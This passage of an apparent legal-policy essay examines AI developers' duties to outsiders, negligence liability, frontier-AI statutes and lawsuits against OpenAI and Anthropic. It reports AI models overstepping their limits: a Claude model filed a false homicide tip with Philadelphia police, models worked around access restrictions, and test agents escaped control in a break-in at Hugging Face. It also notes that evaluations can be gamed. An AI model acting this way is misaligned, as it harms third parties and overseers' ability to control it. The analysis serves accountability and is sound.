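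Suppliers and investors can apply pressure without any votes. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, which the company says are for strategic business partners, and supply much of its computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. Trustees who wanted to pause development for a year would have to consider who would pay the bills. According to Gad Weiss, whom Fried and Reiter cite, venture capitalists who pay in stages can use that leverage to make safety a lower priority, and a valuable founder can block a focus on safety.

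Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir argue that public-interest directors in companies such as OpenAI usually lack shareholder backing or financial leverage, which makes their influence "largely symbolic". Lévesque similarly concludes that both companies put financial interest first.

"Largely symbolic" now looks too strong for OpenAI, given Kolter's testimony about the two formal delays to releases. But if nobody resisted those delays, the company may have lost little by accepting them, and there is no publicly known case in which the committee stopped something the company badly wanted to do.

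OpenAI answers these criticisms by pointing to the people it appoints. When the Foundation announced that Christiano was joining, it said that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". OpenAI can also point to how it handled Astra, a model that approached a critical level of hacking ability in the summer of 2026. It paused some of the training and testing, and said in August that it would adopt new safeguards and update its safety framework. Not For Private Gain gives it some credit for this but objects that the framework should have been ready before the model was. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

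Anthropic's response is to have its founders shield the company from market pressure. The filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters article carried by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Their pledges to give away most of their equity give this claim some support, since founders with fewer shares lose less money by being cautious. But at the offer price, the remaining fifth of each founder's ordinary shares would still be worth about $3.5 billion, and a 2 per cent fall would cost each of them about $70 million.

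Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders helped choose the first ones. The same is true of OpenAI's committee. The public could judge the gamble better if each company had to publish every formal objection by its trustees or safety committee after, say, six months, along with what the company did in response.

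## Setting a standard of care for people outside the company

A committee that can halt a release still has to decide how much danger to outsiders is too much. Two existing standards could guide it. Trust law requires a trustee to manage the beneficiary's property prudently, and negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people.

### Prudence and reasonable care

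American courts trace the duty of prudence to *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), in which trustees had bought company shares that fell in value. The Massachusetts court did not make them pay for the loss, because they had managed the money as sensible people manage their own. Trustees today must use care, skill and caution, along with any special expertise they have. Courts judge them by what they knew or should have found out at the time, so a failed investment is not in itself a breach. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), a case about a company pension plan, the US Supreme Court held that trustees must also keep monitoring investments and remove imprudent ones.

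A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. The hospital in the running example therefore already has some protection. Courts treat breaking a safety statute or ignoring industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, but complying with both is usually not a complete defence.

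In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because neither had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable even though few tug owners supplied radios, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A frontier developer therefore could not defend a weak test merely by showing that its competitors used the same one. Even informal promises may count. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), leaders of AI companies signed a self-policing agreement at the White House in September 2026 that President Trump called "morally binding". If companies generally follow it, a jury could treat one company's failure to do so as evidence of carelessness.

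The prudence standard fits outsiders poorly in one respect. A trustee may put a tenth of a fund into risky shares because the beneficiary who could lose the money also gets any gains, but the hospital gets no share of the developer's gains. The standard of reasonable care developed for strangers who bear risks that other people create, so it is the better starting point for a duty to non-users. Trust law is more useful as a guide to how developers should make decisions, particularly through its duties to investigate and monitor.

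### What a fiduciary standard would add

The main advantage of fiduciary duties over negligence law is that they apply before anyone is injured. A developer that owed a hospital a duty of candour would have to disclose a worrying test result before releasing the model. A board that never tested the model's hacking ability would breach its duty even if nobody ever used it to attack a hospital.

Fiduciary law would also bar people with conflicts of interest from deciding whether to release a model. In a negligence case, the jury decides whether the release was reasonable, and an executive with $5 million in shares can make a reasonable decision. A strict fiduciary rule would disqualify her because of her shares, whatever she decided. Since developers pay much of their staff in stock, that rule would exclude almost everyone who understands the model. A workable version would let those employees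 give evidence and advice but leave the approval to people without shares.

A fiduciary standard would not determine how long a company should wait. One careful board might give hospitals 60 days' warning and another might give 90, and both could meet a standard of prudence or reasonable care. Comparing the drawbacks of waiting with the harm it prevents would give part of the answer. A hospital would still have trouble proving that an intruder used a particular model, and fiduciary duties would not give a company the money to compensate the victims of a disaster.

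A legislature can also impose these duties without calling them fiduciary. American manufacturers are not considered trustees of their customers, but they must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a seriously hazardous defect, even if it has not hurt anyone.

### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers. It is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to them already, but many legal scholars want to replace it with one of these:

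- strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, under which a company pays for the harm however careful it was;
- products liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause;
- vicarious liability, under which a developer would answer for its model's behaviour as an employer answers for an employee's.

Products liability generally follows a commercial sale, so it would probably not cover a model that escapes during testing, stolen weights, or many models that developers give away. Most states have not decided whether software is a product at all. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the model, which the law does not regard as a person. Negligence avoids these problems because it applies to the developer's own careless conduct. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why this matters, since OpenAI was still testing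 the models responsible. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar case, in which a model under test creates a computer worm that escapes and damages machines around the world, and thought the developer could plausibly be liable.

Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that it can deter developers from releasing models that mostly benefit other people. Suppose a model that finds software flaws would earn its developer $5 million, save hospitals $30 million by helping them repair their systems, and cause an average of $10 million in damage that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society would gain $25 million from its release. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the damage and would lose $5 million, so it wouldn't release the model. Under negligence law, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards and not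 be liable for the remaining damage.

The people who suffer the $10 million of damage would then get nothing, though other people profited from exposing them to it. Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside fairness between the two sides, partly because preventing harm may matter far more when the risks are enormous, but a legislator drafting a duty to the public may want to consider it. Strict liability also gives even a careful developer a financial reason to release fewer models, which negligence law does not.

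### Financial and emotional losses

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much better than their income or peace of mind. In December 1997, part of the wall of an office tower on Madison Avenue in New York collapsed, and the city closed the streets around it. A nearby delicatessen had to shut for five weeks. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), New York's highest court held that the delicatessen could not sue over its lost business. A closed street costs everyone who does business there money, and the judges could find no sensible way to limit who could sue.

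The damages the hospital could recover would depend on what the intruders did. If they destroyed its equipment, it could claim for the equipment and normally for the resulting loss of income. If they only locked its files, the developer would argue that they had damaged no property, and courts disagree about whether data counts as property. A patient injured because the emergency department had lost the use of its computers could claim for the injury. A clinic that lost a week's income because the hospital could not process its blood tests probably could not claim for that income.

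AI widens this gap. Ramakrishnan describes a sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and a model that severely distresses a child by talking to her sexually. A person who did these things would have committed a deliberate wrong. The model cannot commit one in law, and the developer was only careless about financial or emotional harm, so nobody is liable. Ramakrishnan calls this the remedial black-hole problem.

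He proposes that courts extend the developer's duty of care. A developer would have to take care not to release an agent that does things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. Courts could also, or instead, consider whether the model's behaviour violated the clear safety expectations of consumers or third parties. He mentions fiduciary law as one body of law that could help define the duty.

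The extension is fairly modest. It would probably not help the tenant in the earlier example, whose landlord's AI agent exchanged friendly messages with her until her deadline passed. A human letting agent who did the same without lying would usually have committed no tort or crime. Developers could also object that fraud depends on what someone knew and intended, which is hard to establish for a model. The test based on safety expectations avoids that difficulty, but it would require juries to decide what people expect of a technology that changes every few months.

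A victim also has to prove what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" for egregious cases, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. It would let a jury infer carelessness from the chatbot's behaviour alone, without expert evidence about its training. A more aggressive version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Neither version would help the hospital much, because a model that writes good code for an intruder has not obviously malfunctioned.

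Courts have had few chances to consider these ideas. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death to proceed, but in January 2026 the companies involved agreed to settle it and four related cases. Settlements compensate families but don't establish what the law requires of other developers.

### When someone else misuses the model

The hospital's claim faces another obstacle because a criminal carried out the attack. Courts commonly excuse a careless company if it could not have foreseen that someone would misuse its product. Van der Merwe and colleagues think misuse of AI will be fairly easy to foresee, since the developers themselves warn about it. But judges have some freedom in deciding what was foreseeable, and some have shielded manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse because they thought liability would be bad for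 society. States have disagreed about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, so the outcome of the hospital's claim might also depend on the state.

The chain would also need evidence that the intruder used this model and could not have done as much without it. Logs might show this if the model runs on the developer's servers. If the intruder downloaded the weights and ran the model himself, the developer would have no logs.

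Under the rule on foreseeability, the more thoroughly a developer tests its model for hacking ability, and the more it publishes, the easier it becomes to prove that it foresaw the attack. Because society relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers, Ramakrishnan calls liability "in certain respects perverse." He concludes that lawsuits cannot replace regulation before release, in which officials or neutral experts check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

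A legislature could reduce the problem by making the tests compulsory, so that a developer that skipped them would be in breach and could not plead ignorance as a defence. It could also limit the use of safety reports in damages suits, as American law does after air crashes by excluding the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions.

### Careful conduct, step by step

Under either standard, a court or regulator would examine what the developer did, from planning a model to monitoring it in use. Seven steps cover most of this process, and a company can fake any of them.

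1. Identify the hazards. The developer lists who could get hurt and how, including during testing. Hospitals belong on the list for a model that can break into computers. If the list is the same for three successive models, or includes only dangers for which the company already has a safeguard, somebody probably copied it.

2. Test for them. Testers could build a replica of a hospital's network and compare how far untrained people get with and without the model. They need to give it the tools and time that a determined intruder would. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) accepts that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. A test on an earlier version of the model, or a passing mark that moved after the results came in, should make a regulator suspicious.

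3. Get outside review. Reviewers need access to the model, enough time and the right to publish. After its models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic published a transcript so that others could build on its analysis. That is useful, but outsiders cannot test a model by reading one transcript. Reviewers who receive a slide deck two days before the launch are only decoration.

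4. Set a stopping rule. Before anyone sees the results, the company writes down which result will delay the release and who may lift the delay. For example, it might wait 90 days if untrained testers break into the replica network twice as often with the model as without it. A promise not to release a model with "unacceptable risk" stops nothing unless it includes a measure. The company also has no real rule if it rewrites the threshold in the week that a model crosses it.

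5. Record the decision. The minutes should give the evidence, the alternatives, any dissent and the financial interests of the people who decided. Directors already have a reason to keep such minutes, because their oversight duty covers the company's central risks. Minutes that somebody wrote after the release, or that contain no argument against it, are worth little.

6. Watch after release. The developer looks for misuse and keeps its logs long enough to investigate. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for tests in which Claude had reached the open internet. All four incidents it found had occurred in evaluations that one outside partner built, a pattern that is easy to miss without searching the whole record. A company may store every conversation and still have no monitoring if nobody reads them or searches them automatically.

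7. Report incidents. The people affected need to hear quickly, with enough detail to protect themselves, and so does the regulator. If victims learn about an incident from a newspaper, or the report gives no cause and no dates, the company has reported it in name only.

### What legislation requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligance Act, covers several of these steps. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), its main requirements are that the most advanced developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty, according to another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025). This improves on voluntary frameworks by making a company's published promises enforceable, but it also gives the company's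 lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that cost one hospital $80 million and injured nobody would fall far below it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but by August wanted a stricter version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

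New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires frameworks and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act still binds it. For the most powerful models, the code follows the seven steps quite closely. A company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model, usually bring in independent evaluators, and keep monitoring after release.

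| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Who writes the detailed standard | The developer, in its own framework | The developer, in its own framework | The code, for companies that sign it |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
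| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum European penalty would be €1.2 billion. California's $1 million penalty would hardly affect such a company's decision about a release, though the publicity might.

None of these laws gives the hospital a right to a warning. In California, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the legislature exempted them from public-records requests, so the hospital could not get them that way either. The legislature found that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it did not make such care a legal duty. A court hearing a negligence claim might still treat a breach of the framework as evidence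 of carelessness. How California implements the law could also matter elsewhere, as Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page did not describe any suspect. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

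According to the police department, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the company's report gives the date as 8 October. The police found the tip in their records and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached the investigators. They called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

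Anthropic published its account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. It describes the tip alongside several other incidents. One model used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee, and another ran commands on a university's server. Anthropic says most of these were cases of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. It thinks the model wrote the tip as example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. It judged the real-world impact of all the incidents to be minimal, notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also changed its training and cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

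Philadelphia would have had a weak negligence claim, since the tip injured nobody and damaged no property. Ramakrishnan's extension might bring the conduct within a developer's duty. In Pennsylvania it is a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence when you know you have none, though what Claude knew is open to dispute. Even if the developer owed a duty, the city would have to show a loss to recover damages, and it had none because the tip went to spam. The incident was also far below the thresholds in SB 53.

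A duty of candour fits the case better, but it covers only part of the delay the police complained about. For the first 72 days Anthropic did not know about the tip, so any fault lay in its monitoring. Letting a model fill in forms on live websites and taking that long to notice what it had sent was a failure of care, and it accounts for most of the delay.

Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police what it knew. The company says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. Nine days is a reasonable time to prepare a full explanation, but the first notice needed only a few lines asking the police to disregard the tip. If the tip had not gone to spam, a detective could have spent those days looking for a witness who did not exist.

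Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is compatible with candour, which requires telling the people who need the information to protect themselves, in this case the website operators. Publishing the details before the operators had repaired their systems could have helped intruders.

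Anthropic disclosed the incidents voluntarily, and outsiders have to take its word for how many there were. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that works on AI oversight, found the disclosure encouraging and added that the incidents showed "the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

A duty to tell outsiders about incidents is therefore weak without a duty to look for them. A statute could require developers whose models act on other people's systems to check those models' logs every seven days, notify anyone affected within 72 hours of finding a problem, and send a full explanation within a month. Under that rule, Philadelphia would have heard about the false tip by 28 July.

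## Choosing who can enforce the duty and with what remedies

A 72-hour deadline for warning outsiders helps them only if someone has standing to sue a developer for missing it. In federal court, plaintiffs must show that the defendant has injured them or is about to, and that a ruling would help. States set their own rules, and California's courts hear some plaintiffs whom a federal court would turn away.

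| Possible enforcer | Legal basis | Main obstacle | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Supervision of charities; consumer and nuisance law | Few staff, and nobody can make the office sue | California's and Florida's suits against OpenAI |
| Donor | Conditions attached to a gift | Proving the conditions and suing in time | *Musk v. OpenAI* |
| Shareholder | Directors' duties | The size of stake required, and courts' deference to boards | None yet over a public benefit |
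| User | Contract and consumer law | Small losses that are hard to notice | A class action over Claude's usage limits |
| Non-user | Negligence and nuisance | Often no injury until it is too late | *Hunt v. OpenAI* |
| Non-profit group | California's unfair-competition law | Showing a loss of its own | Public Citizen and others against five developers |
| Regulator | Whatever statute creates its powers | No American agency can stop a release | Federal and European inquiries |

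### Why charities answer to attorneys general

A charity has no owner to notice if its trustees misuse the money, and its beneficiaries are often too large and vague a group for any one member to have a claim. English law gave the Crown the job of protecting the public's interest, and Latsonas traces the role of attorneys general to that rule.

Judges also worried about letting anyone sue. A charity for the poor might spend its funds on lawyers, and two plaintiffs might demand opposite things. A single public official can decide which complaints should go to court and settle on everyone's behalf.

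There are a few exceptions. A trustee can sue her fellow trustees, and courts sometimes let people with a special interest in the charity sue. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), a court in Washington, DC, let elderly women who were eligible for a free home challenge the trustees' plan to close it. The women were a small group that the court could identify, but OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so this exception would not let the hospital in the running example enforce it. California also lets a private person ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, but the attorney general can refuse and keeps control of any case he allows.

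### Staff, politics and jurisdiction

Most of these offices are small. A 2016 survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted about 350 full-time staff overseeing charities across all the states, and nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time employee. The offices deal mostly with sham fundraisers and treasurers who steal. Judging whether an AI model is safe to release takes different skills, so it matters that the 2025 terms let California hire experts at the OpenAI Foundation's expense, though only for some questions.

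The attorneys general of California and Delaware are elected politicians who may want higher office. Delaware also earns much of its budget from the fees of companies that incorporate there, which gives its officials a reason not to drive them away. Nobody can compel an attorney general to act. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* reports that the consumer group, which could only ask, wrote a second time to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, urging him to investigate OpenAI's non-profit status.

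An attorney general's power over charities also covers few developers, since OpenAI is the only leading one that a charity controls. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust that only the company and certain stockholders can enforce, and Google, Meta and SpaceX have neither a controlling charity nor such a trust. An attorney general must rely on ordinary business law to act against these companies.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

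California Attorney General Bonta used such laws even against OpenAI when he sued the company and the Foundation on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models and tested them in an environment it should have known was flawed, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control.

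*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it fears for hospital systems, among other things. OpenAI replied that Attorney General Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

A year earlier, Bonta had secured promises about OpenAI's mission that, among state officials, only he and his Delaware counterpart could enforce. His choice of ordinary business law suggests that a careless test is easier to prove than a breach of duty to humanity. The penalties may be modest, however. Unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents once. Bonta also says the company misled consumers, and the total could be far larger if a court counted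 each misled consumer.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists counts of deceptive trade practices, negligence and product liability, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. In September, Uthmeier asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that this motion was still pending in mid-November, that eight more states sued OpenAI in October, and that the company paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing until it had added safeguards.

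Uthmeier is a Republican and Bonta a Democrat, so party politics has not protected the company so far. The pause also shows that an attorney general can change a developer's conduct before any judge rules, which is probably a bigger advantage than the penalties.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Donors traditionally lost any right to sue once they had made a gift. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), Connecticut's Supreme Court held that a foundation could not sue a university that had closed its nursing school after accepting the foundation's money for nursing scholarships. Many states have since allowed a donor who sets up a charitable trust to enforce it, but a donor who makes an outright gift has a weaker claim.

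Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested how far a donor can enforce a charity's duties. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and sued in federal court in California on 5 August 2024. By trial, his two main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He said that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had moved a charity's staff and inventions into a business that made insiders rich. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

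Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk sought to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company, and that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's own Foundation. None of that money would have gone to Musk, because when trustees misuse a charity's property, the charity gets it back.

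Whether a trust existed depended on old messages. Altman had asked for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied that they should discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Altman later described a non-profit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. Musk's lawyers called this a condition. OpenAI's lawyers called it too vague to create a trust. They added that the charity had spent the money years ago and was now one of the best-funded non-profits in the world.

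Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to block OpenAI's restructuring immediately but offered a quick trial, because so much depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. That October, OpenAI (2025) asked her to decide without a trial that Musk lacked standing and had no trust to enforce. The case still went to trial, starting in Oakland on 27 April 2026.

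On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could accept or reject its verdict. She accepted it at once, dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, and said a short written ruling would follow, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

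Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on their form, so the merits remain undecided.

Musk's lawyers said they would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No decision on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date on which Musk should have known enough to sue is a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

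### What the case means for donors

*Musk v. OpenAI* did not rule out donors enforcing a charity's purpose. The case reached trial despite every attempt to stop it, and a donor who attached a clear written condition to a gift and sued promptly might win.

Suing promptly is hard when a charity changes gradually. Musk had three years to bring the claim for breach of trust, so he had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the breach before August 2021. OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk said that he understood what had happened only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. A donor who sues after the first small change will be told that nothing serious has happened, but one who waits for a serious change may be too late. California's attorney general has ten years to bring this kind of claim, and so could sue until 2029 if the breach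 dated from 2019.

Donors may also have motives of their own. Musk had started a competing company, xAI, before he sued, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he wanted to damage a rival. He could still be right about the law, and perhaps only a rival billionaire would have paid for such a lawsuit, but the public cannot count on someone like him to settle the case on terms that serve its interests.

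The case hardly dealt with safety. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about it and would not let lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a trial about AI damaging humanity might happen one day, but "that is not this trial". A donor can ask whether a charity used its property as promised, which is a different question from whether a model is too dangerous to release. Most frontier developers have never had donors who could ask either question.

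### The stockholder's threshold

Section 367 of Delaware's corporate law limits who can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) for failing to balance the interests they are required to consider. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares are listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

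Going public makes an enormous difference for a company the size of a frontier developer.

| Company | Value | Stake needed while private | Stake needed once listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical developer | $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI, still private | About $852 billion in May 2026 | About $17 billion | $2 million |
| Anthropic, listed in November 2026 | $1.5 trillion at listing | $30 billion | $2 million |

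The hypothetical developer's threshold falls by a factor of 10,000, from 2 per cent of the company to 0.0002 per cent. The figure for Anthropic's value is from *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives the offer price as $83, at which a stockholder needed 24,097 shares to sue. At the opening price of $111.50, she needed 17,938.

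Before a company lists its shares, almost no one can enforce the balancing requirement. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and the Foundation owns 26 per cent, so either can enforce it alone. An employee with $5 million in shares would need to join with about 3,400 colleagues who each held as much. After a listing, any large pension fund can enforce the requirement, and so can a campaign group that can raise $2 million and is willing to risk it on one company's stock.

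Stockholders who bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf, must normally have owned shares when the directors made the challenged decision. They must also ask the board to sue first or show that asking would be pointless. The court then applies the section 365 test, which is lenient toward directors, and any damages go to the company. An order that makes the board reconsider is a more realistic aim.

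The low threshold also does not favour the public in particular. Investors' returns are one of the interests that directors must balance, so a hedge fund with $2 million in shares could sue over a 90-day delay that protected hospitals. The fund would probably lose, for the same reason that a safety campaigner would.

Texas allows much higher barriers to derivative suits. Since 2025 it has let listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3 per cent for bringing one, which is $30 billion of stock in a $1 trillion company. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so any plan to use stockholder suits against every frontier developer has to take this rule into account.

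### Users and other people at risk

Users can sue under their contracts and consumer law, and some do. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* describes a proposed class action claiming that Anthropic exaggerated how much use its most expensive subscriptions allow. The judge narrowed the case but let it continue, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading". A user knows when she has run out of messages, but not whether a model flattered her because the company trained it to increase return visits, so a duty of loyalty is much harder for her to enforce. Some companies' terms also send disputes to private arbitration, where a $20 loss is rarely worth pursuing.

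The hospital has fewer legal options. It can sue for negligence after an attack, subject to the limits on financial losses, but beforehand it usually cannot show that it faces more danger than anyone else. Tamlyn Hunt's suit against OpenAI in Hawaii failed partly for this reason. A state law could partly solve this problem by giving hospitals a right to a warning, so that a hospital that did not get one would have a specific complaint. Federal courts might still require proof of real harm, so the law should let hospitals sue in state court.

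### The Public Citizen suit

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They did not need to claim that anyone was a fiduciary, because California's unfair-competition law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws, so a business that breaks a hacking statute also violates the unfair-competition law.

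Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that all this is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of the community.

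Much of the groups' evidence comes from statements by the companies and their executives. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. It also cites Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company raises the possibility that the entire insurance industry could not cover a catastrophic incident. The groups also cite incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in and the false tip to Philadelphia's police.

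EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits are asking a judge to bar five AI developers from building or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of the complaint. The order would also stop the developers from using AI to conduct or direct research into more capable systems without human control.

In a fiduciary claim, the groups would first have to establish a relationship and an undertaking, and the court would then examine whether the developer made a particular decision for the right reasons. Here they need only show that a business practice is illegal or unfair, regardless of whom it harms. They can therefore sue Google and Meta, which never promised a duty to humanity, on the same basis as OpenAI. But the freeze is a very blunt remedy, because it would stop a model that helps hospitals repair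 their software along with one that helps intruders break in.

None of the companies had filed a defence by 13 November, but the likely arguments are fairly clear.

Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had standing under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Irreplaceable says it had to move resources from other work to deal with AI risks. This may be enough, because California's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that a doctors' group could sue after spending staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit itself does not count.

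No statute forbids developing a more capable model, and an executive's warning about the future does not break any law. The groups have a stronger argument about hacking, which is already illegal, although hacking statutes usually require intent. The nuisance argument is also difficult because a private party normally cannot sue over a public nuisance without suffering a special injury.

The companies can argue that legislators, not courts, should decide whether to halt an industry. California's judges may decline to issue an injunction under this law when doing so would draw them into complicated economic policy. The companies can also point to SB 53, which regulates frontier developers without banning what they do.

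A total freeze therefore looks unlikely. A judge could much more easily justify a narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on systems with a path to the internet.

### Regulators

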